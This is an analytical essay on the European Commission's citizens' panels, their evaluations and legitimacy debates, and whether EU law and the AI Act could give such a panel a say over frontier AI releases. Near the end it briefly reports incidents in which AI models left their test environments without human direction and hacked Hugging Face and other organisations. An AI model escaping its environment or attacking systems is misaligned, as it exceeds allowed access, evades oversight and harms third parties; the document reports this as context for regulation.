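The 2021–2022 panels worked for three institutions and could discuss almost anything within a broad theme. Each later panel works for the Commission alone and answers one question, which the organisers write in advance. About 150 people meet over three weekends. The first three of these later panels were pilots. Their members met in Brussels for the first and last sessions and online for the second, and worked in 12 groups that each wrote one or two recommendations.

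The Commission's communication department runs each panel together with the department responsible for the subject. Contractors, including Missions Publiques and Kantar, do much of the practical work. Both companies also worked on the 2021–2022 panels.

The fullest evaluation of the pilots is *Assessing the European Citizens’ Panels* (2023), which the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung published with the European Policy Centre. Three researchers observed all three panels and interviewed some of their organisers. Two of them, Johannes Greubel and Perle Petit, had already written critically about the Conference's panels or their follow-up, so they could compare the pilots with the Conference's panels.

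The officials interviewed cared more about getting better evidence for policy and better contact with the public than about making the EU more democratic. This fits the Commission's decision to act alone. The Commission has a near-monopoly on proposing EU laws, and it treats the panels as part of its own preparation, alongside its public consultations. Members of the European Parliament criticised the Commission for leaving out the other institutions.

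The pilots also dropped the 70% threshold. Members rated each recommendation on a scale, and all of them went to the Commission regardless of score. Officials can see from the scores how strongly a panel supports each idea, which they could not see from the Conference's published lists. But members could no longer reject a recommendation, and some on the learning mobility panel asked what the vote was for.

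### Nine panels in four years

*Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (Petit and Oleart, 2026) gives the dates of the first six panels, and Mehr Demokratie's *EU seeks citizens’ support for preparedness* gives those of the eighth.

| Panel | Dates | What the Commission wanted it for |
|---|---|---|
| Food waste | December 2022 – February 2023 | A revision of the EU's main law on waste |
| Virtual worlds | February – April 2023 | A policy paper |
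| Learning mobility | March – April 2023 | A non-binding recommendation on studying and training abroad |
| Energy efficiency | February – April 2024 | Policy on saving energy in homes, public bodies and firms |
| Hatred in society | April – May 2024 | Future laws and initiatives |
| EU budget | March – May 2025 | The next long-term budget |
| Intergenerational fairness | Late 2025 | A strategy on fairness between generations |
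| Preparedness | March – May 2026 | Carrying out an existing strategy |
| Democratic resilience | September – November 2026 | Building on an existing plan |

Attendance seems to have improved. According to the European Commission's *Citizens' Engagement Platform*, 1,160 people had taken part in the first eight panels by the time the ninth began. That is an average of 145 for panels of 150, a shortfall of about 3%, compared with 12% at the first sessions in 2021. But the Commission may be counting everyone who attended at least one session, which would overstate attendance.

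The subjects have also become weightier. Later panels have discussed the EU's budget and its readiness for emergencies, whose importance is more obvious than that of the three pilots' subjects. Bertelsmann Stiftung's researchers found that the Commission chose the pilots' subjects without an overall plan. It needed subjects on which it would publish something by mid-2023, and it wanted ones that would interest citizens and produce practical results. None was a flagship proposal. Learning mobility mostly concerns people who are already fairly privileged, and many members of that panel struggled to see the point of it.

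Timing has not improved in the same way. Members of the hatred panel handed over 21 recommendations a few weeks before the 2024 European elections (Missions Publiques, *What conclusions for the European Citizens' Panel on combating hatred?*), when the Commission was near the end of its term. The budget panel's final recommendations are dated 19 May 2025 (European Commission, *Documents*), and the Commission proposed the budget eight weeks later, on 16 July. Few governments could rewrite a seven-year budget in that time. That August, the Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki was still asking the EU to "effectively implement" the panel's recommendations (*Revitalising and Protecting European Democracies*, 2025).

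The two panels of 2026 came after the plans they dealt with. The Commission had published its Preparedness Union Strategy in March 2025, a year before the preparedness panel met. The European Commission (2026) said the panel's 20 recommendations would feed into the strategy's implementation. Agence Europe's *Panel of European citizens sends European Commission list of recommendations* reports that one was for an emergency brochure to help every household cope alone for at least 72 hours, the goal the strategy had already set. Members also wanted colour codes to make warning systems consistent across Europe, and local "knowledge centres" where people could learn how to respond to an emergency. These are sensible details, and asking citizens how to carry out a plan is a legitimate use of a panel, but von der Leyen had promised in 2022 that citizens would have a say before the Commission made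 its proposals.

### Food waste: a binding law

The food waste panel is the best test among the pilots because a binding law followed. The law's central decision was how much food waste each country must cut by 2030. On 5 July 2023 the Commission proposed cuts of 10% in food processing and manufacturing and 30% per person in shops, restaurants and households combined.

The Commission asked the panel what governments, businesses and citizens should do to reduce food waste, but did not ask about these targets. The public consultation on the law had ended in August 2022, four months before the panel first met, and the organisers acknowledged that the panel was too late to affect the drafting. In its defence, the Commission said members could instead influence how countries later met the targets.

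The Commission attached the panel's recommendations to its proposal. But in the accompanying impact assessment, which sets out the Commission's evidence and the options it considered, officials wrote that the recommendations had a "broader scope than the current initiative". They wrote that the recommendations would support the Commission's other work on food waste and guide member states. Bertelsmann Stiftung's researchers concluded that the panel's effect on the law was rather limited.

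Officials gave a more favourable account in interviews, saying that they had used the results as evidence when choosing between policy options, not just to support decisions they had already made. This may well be true, but the researchers do not name an option that was chosen because of the panel, and by then the departments involved had begun promoting panels within the Commission.

The law's later history makes the omission of the targets look more important. The Parliament wanted to raise the targets to 20% and 40%, but the Council did not, and the law they adopted in September 2025 kept the Commission's 10% and 30%. If the panel had discussed how ambitious the targets should be, one side could have used its answer in the negotiations.

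On the last day of the food waste panel, experts from the Commission's health and food department also rewrote one recommendation shortly before the vote, and members did not have enough time to discuss the changes. In another group, a member talked to an expert during a break and then suggested naming the expert's own organisation as the body to carry out a recommendation. These two incidents don't discredit the whole panel, but they show how easily people with an interest in the outcome can reach members when the institution that commissioned the panel supplies some of the experts.

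### Virtual worlds: the panel closest to AI

Virtual worlds are digital environments where people meet and act through avatars, and the metaverse is a network of such worlds. In 2022 Thierry Breton, then the internal market commissioner, called the metaverse one of the "pressing challenges" facing the EU. The Commission was already running workshops on the technology, mostly with companies and academics. According to Petit and Oleart, Missions Publiques had been lobbying the Commission for a panel on technology.

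The panel resembles a possible one on frontier AI. It dealt with a fast-changing technology that few members understood and whose effects nobody could predict with confidence, and foreign companies such as Meta were leading its development.

#### What members saw and heard

The organisers asked what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds". They did not ask whether Europe should develop them at all. In the first session, members made collages of good and bad virtual worlds in 2050 and visited nine stands, run mainly by creative agencies, IT consultants and technology providers. For the second session, members controlled avatars on a virtual reality platform built for the panel.

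They had less help in understanding the subject. In the first session they wrote down questions for the experts, who answered them only in a short discussion at the end of the last day. An improv theatre group gave comic answers to the same questions. Late in the third session, when the groups were finalising their recommendations, one member still wanted to know what the metaverse was.

The two evaluations differ on the experts, although Petit worked on both. In 2023 she and her colleagues thought this panel had the widest range of voices of the three pilots, including a visual artist, though the artist had less time than others and took no questions. In 2026 she and Alvaro Oleart counted the speakers by background. Commission staff were the largest group, followed by academics and researchers, then company representatives and IT consultants. One speaker came from Renault, and the organisers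 showed a three-minute promotional film about the carmaker's "industrial metaverse". They neither identified it as advertising nor offered a critical view. Both assessments can be right, because the other two pilots relied even more on experts with links to the Commission.

#### What they recommended, and what the Commission did

The panel produced 23 recommendations, more than a quarter of them on research, innovation, development and jobs. Only one mentioned binding legislation. Another mentioned penalties for companies, but put rewards for good behaviour first. Members generally wanted companies, researchers and the EU to cooperate, and one recommendation included a concern that regulation might make European firms less competitive.

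The Commission published its policy paper on 11 July 2023, eleven weeks after the last session. It promised to promote the panel's guiding principles and prepare guidance for the public. It also set out plans to support industry and research, in line with its existing digital policy programme, but did not propose a new law. In February 2024 it held an online event to tell panel members how it had used their work.

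The 2023 evaluation found that the paper referred to the panel throughout and explained how the Commission had taken its results into account, which was much better than the treatment of the food waste panel. But Petit and Oleart say that the Commission mostly kept the panel's contribution separate and cited it to reinforce its own arguments. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the Commission could have cited the panel often without being much influenced by it. Comparing the paper with a draft from before the panel would settle the matter.

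#### Was it "citizenwashing"?

Petit and Oleart call the panel on virtual worlds "citizenwashing", meaning that an authority creates the illusion of acting for a representative group while disregarding what its members might say. They argue that the organisers narrowed the question, favoured speakers who were positive about the technology, and so obtained recommendations that matched the Commission's pro-business policy. Members heard little about who owned virtual worlds, how companies made money from them, or how much energy and raw material they used.

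The evidence about the question and the speakers is strong, because both researchers attended every session and catalogued the experts. It is harder to show that the question and the speakers determined the result. Perhaps most members wanted Europe to compete in this industry and would have said so even after hearing from its critics.

In 2021–2022, Panel 2 had a much freer agenda than the virtual worlds panel and called for EU licences for handling personal data. The virtual worlds panel recommended nothing as strict. The two panels had different members and subjects, so the comparison is only weak evidence, but the difference is what Petit and Oleart would predict.

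The word "citizenwashing" also implies bad faith, but the evidence for that is thinner. Haste explains a good deal, since the Commission wanted results before the end of its term and one official said it was not the time to experiment with the method. Whatever the motive, members of this panel were never asked a question they could answer with "no", and a panel on approving an AI model would need to be free to give that answer.

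### What the evaluators wanted, and how the Commission replied

Members of the pilot panels were better informed than those of 2021–2022. They received an information kit beforehand, too late to absorb it properly, but it was more than members had in 2021. They also heard at the start how the EU makes laws. A "Knowledge Committee" of five to eight people chose the experts and prepared what the experts would cover. The narrower questions also helped members write recommendations that a particular department could use.

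Bertelsmann Stiftung's researchers nevertheless thought that the Commission had copied too much of the earlier format, faults included. These were their main criticisms of how the panels worked:

- Experts: the policy departments chose the Knowledge Committee's experts and led its work, so the department that would receive the recommendations influenced what members heard. The researchers wanted fewer officials on the committee, and separate sessions for neutral experts and for interested parties such as companies.
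- Fact-checking: answers often came after a group had moved on. When members of the learning mobility panel asked which exchange schemes existed for older people, the reply did not tell them.
- Facilitation: some facilitators explained what each discussion was for and others did not. The groups also worked in isolation, and several discovered near the end that they had written much the same recommendation.
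- Selection: members were again better educated and keener on the EU than the public. The food waste panel's members had only two weeks' notice, which made it hard for carers and shift workers to come.

The duplication didn't trouble Commission officials, who argued that if separate groups reached similar conclusions from the same information, the deliberation had worked. Agreement between independent groups is some evidence that an idea has wide support, but these groups had all heard the same experts, so they would have shared any bias in what they were told.

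The Commission has done more about selection, by switching to door-to-door recruitment, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of panel members' attitudes with the public's since.

#### Parliament, Council and the wider public

A panel that advises only the Commission can influence a proposal, but for most laws the Parliament and the Council then decide whether to amend, adopt or reject it. Bertelsmann Stiftung's researchers hoped that politicians in both institutions would use the recommendations as a guide, but neither institution has promised to do so. In January 2024, after the virtual worlds panel, the Parliament passed its own resolution on virtual worlds, which dealt mostly with the internal market and consumer protection.

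The researchers also wanted the panels to reach more people. The Commission now holds online debates open to anyone alongside the panels, and more than 500 local events accompanied the one on democratic resilience. This is a real effort, though the number of events doesn't measure how many Europeans have heard of the panels.

#### A habit, but not a duty

In 2023 it was unclear whether the panels would survive the next European elections, but they did. In *Closing Session of the European Citizens' Panel on Tackling Hatred in Society*, the Commission now describes them as "a regular feature of democratic life in the EU". Petit and Oleart write that the EU has put over €25 million into at least nine research projects on deliberative democracy since 2023. They see this as a risk because it could make a weak form of participation permanent.

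Panel 2 asked for regular assemblies with a basis in law, held every 12 to 18 months. The Commission has held panels more often than that, about every five months. But no law requires it to hold one, to choose a subject that matters, or to explain why it has rejected a recommendation.

Bertelsmann Stiftung's researchers proposed smaller steps towards this. They wanted the Commission to add panels to its official guidelines for preparing laws, define which proposals count as "key", and hold each panel during the public consultation, as had happened only with the learning mobility panel. They also wanted it to explain publicly, in a form citizens could follow, how it had used the results. The Commission was already writing guidance for its officials and planning feedback events. Those events let panel members ask questions, but the Commission still decides what to tell them.

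### The democratic resilience panel

The most recent panel met in Brussels from 18 to 20 September 2026 and ended on 22 November, when its members gave 23 recommendations to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technological sovereignty, security and democracy. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience* lists artificial intelligence and technological sovereignty, meaning Europe's ability to do without foreign technology, among the main topics. Members also discussed social media safety, reliable information, political accountability, inequality and preparation for crises.

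The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* (2026) describes four groups of recommendations:

- Citizen participation, through lifelong learning and critical thinking.
- The gap between citizens and institutions, which members want to narrow by making political decisions more transparent and politicians more accountable.
- Information and technology, including reliable information, safer online spaces and media literacy.
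- Social cohesion, through solidarity between generations and social groups.

There is no separate group for AI. The technology group is about information and online spaces, so its members probably discussed AI mainly as a source of false or manipulative content rather than as something that might need permission before release. The first group is about equipping people to take part in politics, a more modest form of citizen participation than Panel 2 wanted in 2021.

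Before the final session, the Commission promised that the recommendations would "feed directly" into work that builds on the European Democracy Shield, the plan for protecting democracy it presented in November 2025 (European Commission's *European Citizens’ Panel to deliver recommendations for strengthening EU democracy*). Virkkunen has since said that they "reinforce our commitment" to democratic trust and safer online spaces. That is weak evidence of influence, but it would be unfair to expect more two weeks after the panel ended. It would be better evidence if the Commission adopted a measure that was not in the Shield or changed one that was.

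### Did a narrower question and a single client help?

The later panels improved the quality of the advice more than its effect. Officials can work with about 20 recommendations on food waste, whereas the Conference gave them 326 measures on nearly everything. What happened next is also easier to check, because each panel has a department that is supposed to respond, and often a particular document where the response should appear.

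The Commission wrote the questions for the panels on food waste and virtual worlds, which let it keep the most important choice on each topic for itself. A panel asked only how to carry out a policy will seldom embarrass the institution that convened it, whereas members of the 2021–2022 panels could at least put unwelcome demands on the record, such as an end to most national vetoes.

Having the Commission as the only client has a similar drawback. The Commission can no longer blame other institutions if a panel is ignored, as it could after the Conference, but it chooses the subject, helps to choose the experts, receives the recommendations and then reports on how well it has followed them. No panel has yet clearly persuaded it to drop a policy it wanted or adopt one it had opposed. A panel on frontier AI would benefit from a single question, such as whether to allow a particular release,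 provided that members could hear from the system's critics and that somebody other than the panel's client checked how the answer was used.

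## Why should other Europeans accept what a panel decides?

People who dislike a panel's advice can ignore it, because a politician or official still decides whether to act on it. But if a panel could permit or forbid the release of an AI model, some 450 million people would have to accept the choice of a few hundred strangers, most of them from other countries. Even a leading campaigner for EU panels does not want their decisions to be binding.

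### The case for panels

That campaigner is Kalypso Nicolaidis, a professor at the European University Institute in Florence, writing in *Representing European citizens*. She wants a permanent European assembly chosen by lot. Her essay opens Bauböck and Nicolaidis's *Should a Citizens' Assembly Complement the European Parliament?* (2025), a debate among 25 academics, politicians and practitioners.

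Part of her case is that a lottery could pick anybody, whereas parties choose the candidates for the European Parliament and people outside politics have almost no chance of becoming one. Members chosen by lot have no party to obey and no re-election to worry about. If they serve only briefly, lobbyists have little time to win them over. They also hear competing arguments before they decide, which few voters have time to do.

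Another part is specific to Europe. Nicolaidis sees the EU as a "demoicracy", in which several peoples govern together without merging into one. Governments now do most of the talking between these peoples. On a panel, citizens who want different things have to explain themselves to one another directly, and a Latvian teacher may find she has more in common with an Irish teacher than with other Latvians. Alberto Alemanno, a professor of EU law, argues in the same collection that a permanent assembly would make EU politics more European. Hélène Landemore goes further in *Open Democracy* (2020), and Nicolaidis counts her among the theorists who would replace elections with lotteries. Nicolaidis herself does not want to replace them.

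Equal chance of selection is the weakest of these arguments. In 2021 the average European's chance of a seat was about 1 in 560,000, and country quotas made the chances very unequal. Nicolaidis would prefer the same number of members from every country, which would make a Maltese citizen about 150 times as likely as a German to get a seat. *Enabling the Digital Democratic Revival* (2024), a white paper by an international group of researchers, adds that a lottery is a barrier, because people who aren't drawn can't take part however much they care. Informed judgement and independence from parties are better reasons to listen to a panel, but they don't by themselves oblige other Europeans to accept its decisions.

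### Nobody elected the members, and nobody can remove them

Voters who dislike what a member of the European Parliament has done can vote for somebody else, but they can do nothing about a panel member, who has gone home by the time the decision takes effect. Nicolaidis replies that members take on their role voluntarily and that an assembly can be accountable collectively even if its members are not accountable individually. This makes some sense for a permanent assembly, which has a reputation to protect, but very little for a panel that dissolves after three weekends.

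A better reply is that elections to the European Parliament don't give voters much control either. Fossum, Góra and colleagues (2026), in *Report on the Conference on the Future of Europe*, explain that national parties choose the candidates and that voters have long used these elections to judge their national governments. Once elected, members work in European party groups that few voters know. But this is as good an argument for improving the elections as for adding a panel, and elections still give voters a weak way to remove decision-makers, which a panel doesn't.

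Decisions by unelected judges and regulators also bind people. But judges and regulators apply laws that elected politicians wrote, and they give reasons for their decisions, which a court can usually review. A law could constrain a panel in similar ways by fixing its question and letting a court review the procedure. The panel would still have discretion, because citizens would be asked about an AI model precisely because no law has settled how much risk is acceptable.

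### Deciding for people who did not hear the arguments

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, developed the best-known objection to giving panels power. *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (Lafont, 2017) starts from the idea that people govern themselves only if they can accept the reasons for the laws they must obey. Panels seem to help because they are a "mirror" of the population, and because deliberation acts as a "filter" that replaces first impressions with considered views.

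Lafont argues that deliberation makes a panel less representative of the public. A well-chosen panel resembles the public when it first meets, but its members then learn things and change their minds while everyone else carries on as before. Members of the Belgian panel on AI, for example, came to trust AI more, and there is no reason to think that other Belgians did too. By the end, such a panel no longer shows what the public thinks, though it may show what the public would think if it had the same information.

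Supporters therefore have to choose between two reasons for letting a panel decide. One is that its members are better informed than other citizens, but specialists are often better informed still, and on this reasoning the panel need not resemble the public. The other is that its members are like the rest of us, which becomes less true as they learn.

Lafont also argues that people outside a panel can't know whether they would have sided with its majority. If a perfectly representative panel voted 70 to 30 to allow a model, about three in ten Europeans would probably have voted no even after hearing all the evidence. She compares this to trusting organisations. Someone who trusts Oxfam's advice on poverty cannot also trust the opposite advice from a chamber of commerce, and a panel includes people who hold each view.

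Critics reply that people need not defer to others blindly. Before Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, organisers held a Deliberative Poll, in which a random sample of people discuss an issue and answer the same questions before and after. Many participants arrived opposed to letting Parliament choose the president. They changed their minds when they realised that only the big parties could afford a nationwide campaign, so a direct election might well produce a party politician. Television viewers who learned of this had a sensible reason to reconsider their view.

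The example works well for advice, because the viewers could examine the reason, accept or reject it, and then vote. If the sample had made the decision itself, their trust in it might have been just as reasonable, but they would have had no say. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) answers her critics by separating political, reflective and informational senses of blind deference. In the political sense, she cares whether citizens keep some control over those they defer to, and good reasons for trusting a panel don't give them that control.

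Lafont still sees a use for panels. She thinks a minority could use one to challenge a settled majority opinion, by showing that a representative group adopted the minority's view once properly informed. A panel's verdict on an AI model could serve the same purpose if it reopened a public argument that a company or regulator had treated as closed.

### Do people who took no part accept the result?

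Lafont's argument is about what people ought to accept. Researchers have studied whether people actually do accept a panel's decisions, mostly through survey experiments. *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) surveyed 1,309 people in Ireland and found that involving a panel can make a decision seem more legitimate to the wider public, depending on whether politicians honour its recommendations. This is a problem for the EU, whose panels have rarely received a clear answer to their recommendations.

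The gain also depends on who is on the panel. In a second experiment with 1,308 people, reported in Germann's *Mini publics lack of representativeness and legitimacy beliefs*, even minor biases in a panel's membership substantially reduced the gain in legitimacy, and larger ones could eliminate it. The experiment doesn't show how much the 2021–2022 panels would have lost, but opponents could easily object that the panels' members had an unusually positive view of the EU. Conversely, people in Luxembourg who were neutral or sceptical about panels became more willing to accept a climate assembly's results when they learned that it fairly represented groups like theirs.

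The hardest test is whether people accept a decision they disagree with. Across 15 western European countries, citizens' assemblies are most popular with people who have less education, feel less politically competent and distrust elites. These are the people the EU most needs to win over, but their support depends partly on whether they expect the assembly to agree with them. The National Civic League's *Why Even the “Losers” Embraced the Outcome* describes a more encouraging case, an assembly of about 100 people in June 2023 where members whose side lost still accepted the outcome. But those members had attended, had a chance to speak and heard the other side's reasons. People outside the assembly have had none of this, which is Lafont's complaint.

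All these studies concern panels within one country, so nobody in them had to accept defeat by a panel mostly of foreigners. Acceptance would probably be lower if they did. On a panel of 200 with a 70% threshold, a decision needs 140 votes if everyone votes, so it could pass with all 27 German members against it. Germans already accept that other countries can outvote them in the Council and the Parliament, but under treaties that every member state has ratified. No treaty gives a citizens' panel this authority.

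### Politics without parties or unions

Alvaro Oleart, the political scientist who later criticised the virtual worlds panel with Perle Petit, watched every session of Panels 2 and 4. In *The political construction of the ‘citizen turn’ in the EU* (2023), he objects to how the organisers separated citizens from the organisations that normally speak for them. A factory worker or a refugee has far less influence alone than a banker, and gains some by joining a union, party or association. A panel treats all three as individuals and excludes those organisations.

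Oleart also thinks the panels hid conflict. Members heard from supposedly neutral experts but were not confronted with the rival proposals of the Parliament's political groups. They could therefore avoid saying who should gain and who should lose, and produced what he calls a "wish list". Consultancies such as Missions Publiques also replaced unions and parties as intermediaries. European Democracy Hub's *Mass politics and collective actors in EU democratic innovation* likewise argues that the emphasis on consensus stifles conflict that democracy needs, and that the EU should involve collective organisations.

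Supporters can answer that a lottery is useful because it reaches people whom parties and associations don't speak for. These organisations also have interests of their own. Oleart accepts that assemblies could involve parties and associations and be more closely linked to public debate. Nicolaidis suggests seating politicians and civil society representatives alongside the citizens, though she acknowledges that they would bring their own agendas.

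It would be simpler to let organisations argue before the panel and then leave. Deciding whether to approve an AI model suits this format, because the developer, safety researchers, trade unions and patients' groups would probably disagree, and panel members would have to choose between them. Members also couldn't answer a yes-or-no question with a wish list. This deals with Oleart's complaint about hidden conflict, but only partly with his complaint about organisations, because those that once helped make such decisions would now only give evidence.

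### A decision few people would have followed

Someone who took no part in a national assembly may at least have read about it. Europe has no equivalent public debate, because most people follow politics through national media and parties. Fossum and colleagues think citizens feel only weakly attached to the EU partly because Europe lacks a working public sphere.

The Conference did little to change this. In February 2022, when three of the four panels had finished, the High-Level Advisory Group wrote that most citizens were not aware of the Conference. The group gave no survey figure, so this is an informed impression. Even if no visitor was counted twice, only about 1% of the EU's population visited the Conference's platform. Media coverage also seems to have been thin. Oleart found little beyond a few articles in Euractiv, Politico and other outlets that specialise in the EU, though he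 did not count articles country by country. Nicolaidis, who had hoped for much more, concedes that the wider public largely ignored the Conference and that its panels resembled "mega focus groups".

Few Europeans knew about the panels, partly because there was little to report. Members discussed almost every topic but made no decisions. If a panel were about to keep a popular AI product out of Europe, newspapers in every member state would cover it. People would then know about the panel, but they would learn its verdict much more easily than its reasons, and they would probably argue about it in 27 separate national debates. Nicolaidis and Alemanno hope that a permanent assembly would gradually help create a common debate. It might, but a panel with approval power would need that debate from its first decision.

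### How power changes the objections

When a panel only advises, it matters much less that nobody can remove its members, because the people who make the decision can still lose office. Lafont's objection also mostly no longer applies, since the public has time to consider the panel's reasons and reject them. The lack of a European debate is still a weakness, but a less serious one.

Oleart's objection does not weaken in the same way, because institutions can still use an advisory panel selectively, which is much of what he dislikes. FEPS's *Democracy without Politics in EU Citizen Participation*, a review of his book, summarises his view that public institutions use panels to hide their lack of democratic legitimacy. A panel with real power would be harder to use for show, and parties and unions would have a strong reason to fight over its decisions.

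Giving a panel power makes the other objections stronger. People who disagreed with its decisions would have something to lose, and companies would have a reason to put pressure on its members. Governments would also object. Before the Conference began, 12 of them insisted that it "should not create legal obligations", even though it had no power. Nicolaidis wants her assembly to have some authority of its own, but not to make binding decisions. She argues that no single EU institution can make law alone, and that lawmaking should stay connected to the consent of voters.

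By Lafont's standard, which requires people to be able to contest the decisions they live under, a panel needs more authority to give a permission that cannot be reversed than to refuse one. A refusal imposes on the developer and everyone else who wanted the model, but they can usually campaign and apply again. A permission exposes people to a risk they did not choose, and it may be irreversible. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can recall the copies. This does not mean a panel should always refuse, because refusal can also do permanent harm, for example by delaying a medical advance.

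### Possible remedies

#### A vote by the public

Voters could make the final decision in a referendum, as they did in Ireland. Daniel Freund, a Green member of the European Parliament, includes an optional referendum as a backup in his contribution to the Bauböck and Nicolaidis collection. Nicolaidis suggests that an assembly could write the question, perhaps with several options, much as a council chosen by lot prepared business for the popular assembly in ancient Athens.

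Lafont acknowledges that if voters in a referendum have not followed the panel's work, they will decide on first impressions, and the benefit of deliberation will be lost. The EU also has no procedure for EU-wide referendums and could hardly hold one for every new model. A referendum would be better suited to setting a general rule, such as how much added risk any model may create, which panels could then apply to individual models.

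#### A vote by Parliament

The European Parliament could vote on each panel decision, so that politicians whom voters can remove would be responsible for it. In one version, the panel's decision would take effect unless Parliament rejected it in a recorded vote. The panel would in effect be advisory if Parliament often rejected its decisions, but if Parliament never rejected any, its members could say the panel was responsible, and voters would again be unable to hold anyone to account.

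Politicians would also have to agree to the arrangement. *Consulting Citizens?* (Borońska-Hryniewiecka and Kotýnek Krotký, 2026) calls the political follow-up to the Conference "sobering" and sums up the politicians' attitude in its subtitle, "Be Our Guest – But Only on Our Conditions".

#### Reasons, and more than one panel

A duty to give reasons would take fewer resources. The High-Level Advisory Group wanted the Conference Plenary to explain why it dropped any proposal and could not rework it. Some evidence from other kinds of decision suggests that a public explanation makes people more willing to accept the result, even when they lose. The duty should apply to the panel as well as to those who overrule it. If the panel also published the minority's reasons, people outside it could see which side they agreed with. That would answer part of Lafont's objection.

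*Democracy without Shortcuts*, a guide in the Journal of Deliberative Democracy to the debate about Lafont's book, collects further ideas, including running many panels, linking panels to petitions and parliamentary debates, and holding a "Deliberation Day" on which the wider public would discuss an issue. Running several panels would be particularly useful for a decision about AI. If three panels heard different experts and reached the same answer, it would be harder to blame the result on the choice of members or experts.

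#### A standing panel

Nicolaidis's remedy is a permanent assembly with its own budget, which would not depend on the Commission to convene it. It could learn from experience, build relations with national parliaments and become familiar to the public. She imagines 300 members meeting in different places around Europe, with a third of them replaced every six months. The German-speaking community of Belgium has had a smaller version since 2019, in which a permanent citizens' council works with panels whose members change.

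Rotation also helps small groups. Kalaycı and Micha (2026), in *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies*, use a rule under which any sufficiently similar group deserves a seat if it contains at least this many people:

population ÷ number of seats

In an EU of 450 million people, a group would need 2.25 million members to qualify on a panel of 200, so the Maltese would not. Five panels have 1,000 seats between them, which lowers the threshold to 450,000, and the Maltese would then qualify. Kalaycı and Micha show that a lottery can give everyone an equal chance while keeping both each panel and the running total roughly representative. However, the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of panels grows. It stays much stronger if organisers require only the running total to be representative.

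That compromise may suit an assembly that discusses many subjects over many years. It is less suitable for approving AI models, because if a panel allows a dangerous release, a group that was left out of it gains little from a seat on the next panel.

Permanence also conflicts with one of Nicolaidis's arguments. She relies on quick rotation to protect members from lobbyists, but replacing a third of them every six months would keep each member in place for 18 months, and a company seeking approval would know whom to approach. In the same collection, Graham Smith and David Owen propose a larger membership with specific tasks and a two-stage lottery. If the second draw assigned members to a case just before it began, the assembly could be permanent without giving companies a fixed group to lobby.

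## What power over frontier AI could EU law give a citizens' panel?

Under its present treaties, the EU could let a citizens' panel advise on frontier AI and oblige the Commission to answer it in public. It could probably also let a panel's objection force a vote by elected politicians or ministers. Letting a panel forbid a release on its own judgement would almost certainly require treaty change. A more basic obstacle is that no EU body currently approves frontier models, so there is no approval decision for a panel to share in.

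### What companies must do under the AI Act

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The current legal text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps) meets this test. The Commission can also add a model below that figure to the class.

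A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The company must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. These duties apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

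A company needs no approval from the EU before it trains a frontier model, uses it internally or releases it. When it notifies the Commission, it does not have to wait for a reply.

The closest thing to an approval step is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show they comply. Signatories may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if the systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable" (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*), but the company itself determines this. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories and names Meta as the most prominent company that had not signed by May 2026. Companies that have not signed must show the Commission that they comply in some other adequate way.

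Parliament and Council amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to simplify it. They postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in recruitment, and banned systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. They did not add an approval step for frontier models or remove the main duties of the companies that build them.

### What the Commission can do about a dangerous model

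The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these companies on 2 August 2026 and exercises them through its AI Office. It can:

- demand documents and other information
- evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary
- request that a company comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model
- fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

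Lawyers disagree about how strong the third power is. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot keep a model off the European market and that its powers go no further than fines. This is partly right. The Act lets the Commission "request" a restriction, and it has no provision for officials to switch a model off. But a company can be fined for refusing the request. Christoph puts the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at over €9 billion. A company that expected to earn more than that from a model could still decide to pay.

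The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with companies as the Commission's "first tool of choice", with its formal powers kept for cases where talks are not enough.

The Act already gives a formal role to one panel, the Scientific Panel, which has 60 experts whom the Commission appoints for two years. If they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" with their reasons. The Commission can then decide whether to investigate. Ordinary citizens have no comparable role. They can report suspected breaches involving some AI systems through an online complaint tool, and the AI Office is supposed to consider the interests of "affected persons" when it helps to draw up codes of practice.

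### How far the law reaches before release

The first test of these powers concerns models that companies had not released. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had left their test environment without human direction and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 31 July Anthropic said that its models had hacked three other organisations. Another case, in which OpenAI's models targeted a German website, became public around the beginning of September.

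By then the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

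The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. There are three main arguments for applying the Act anyway, but none is conclusive.

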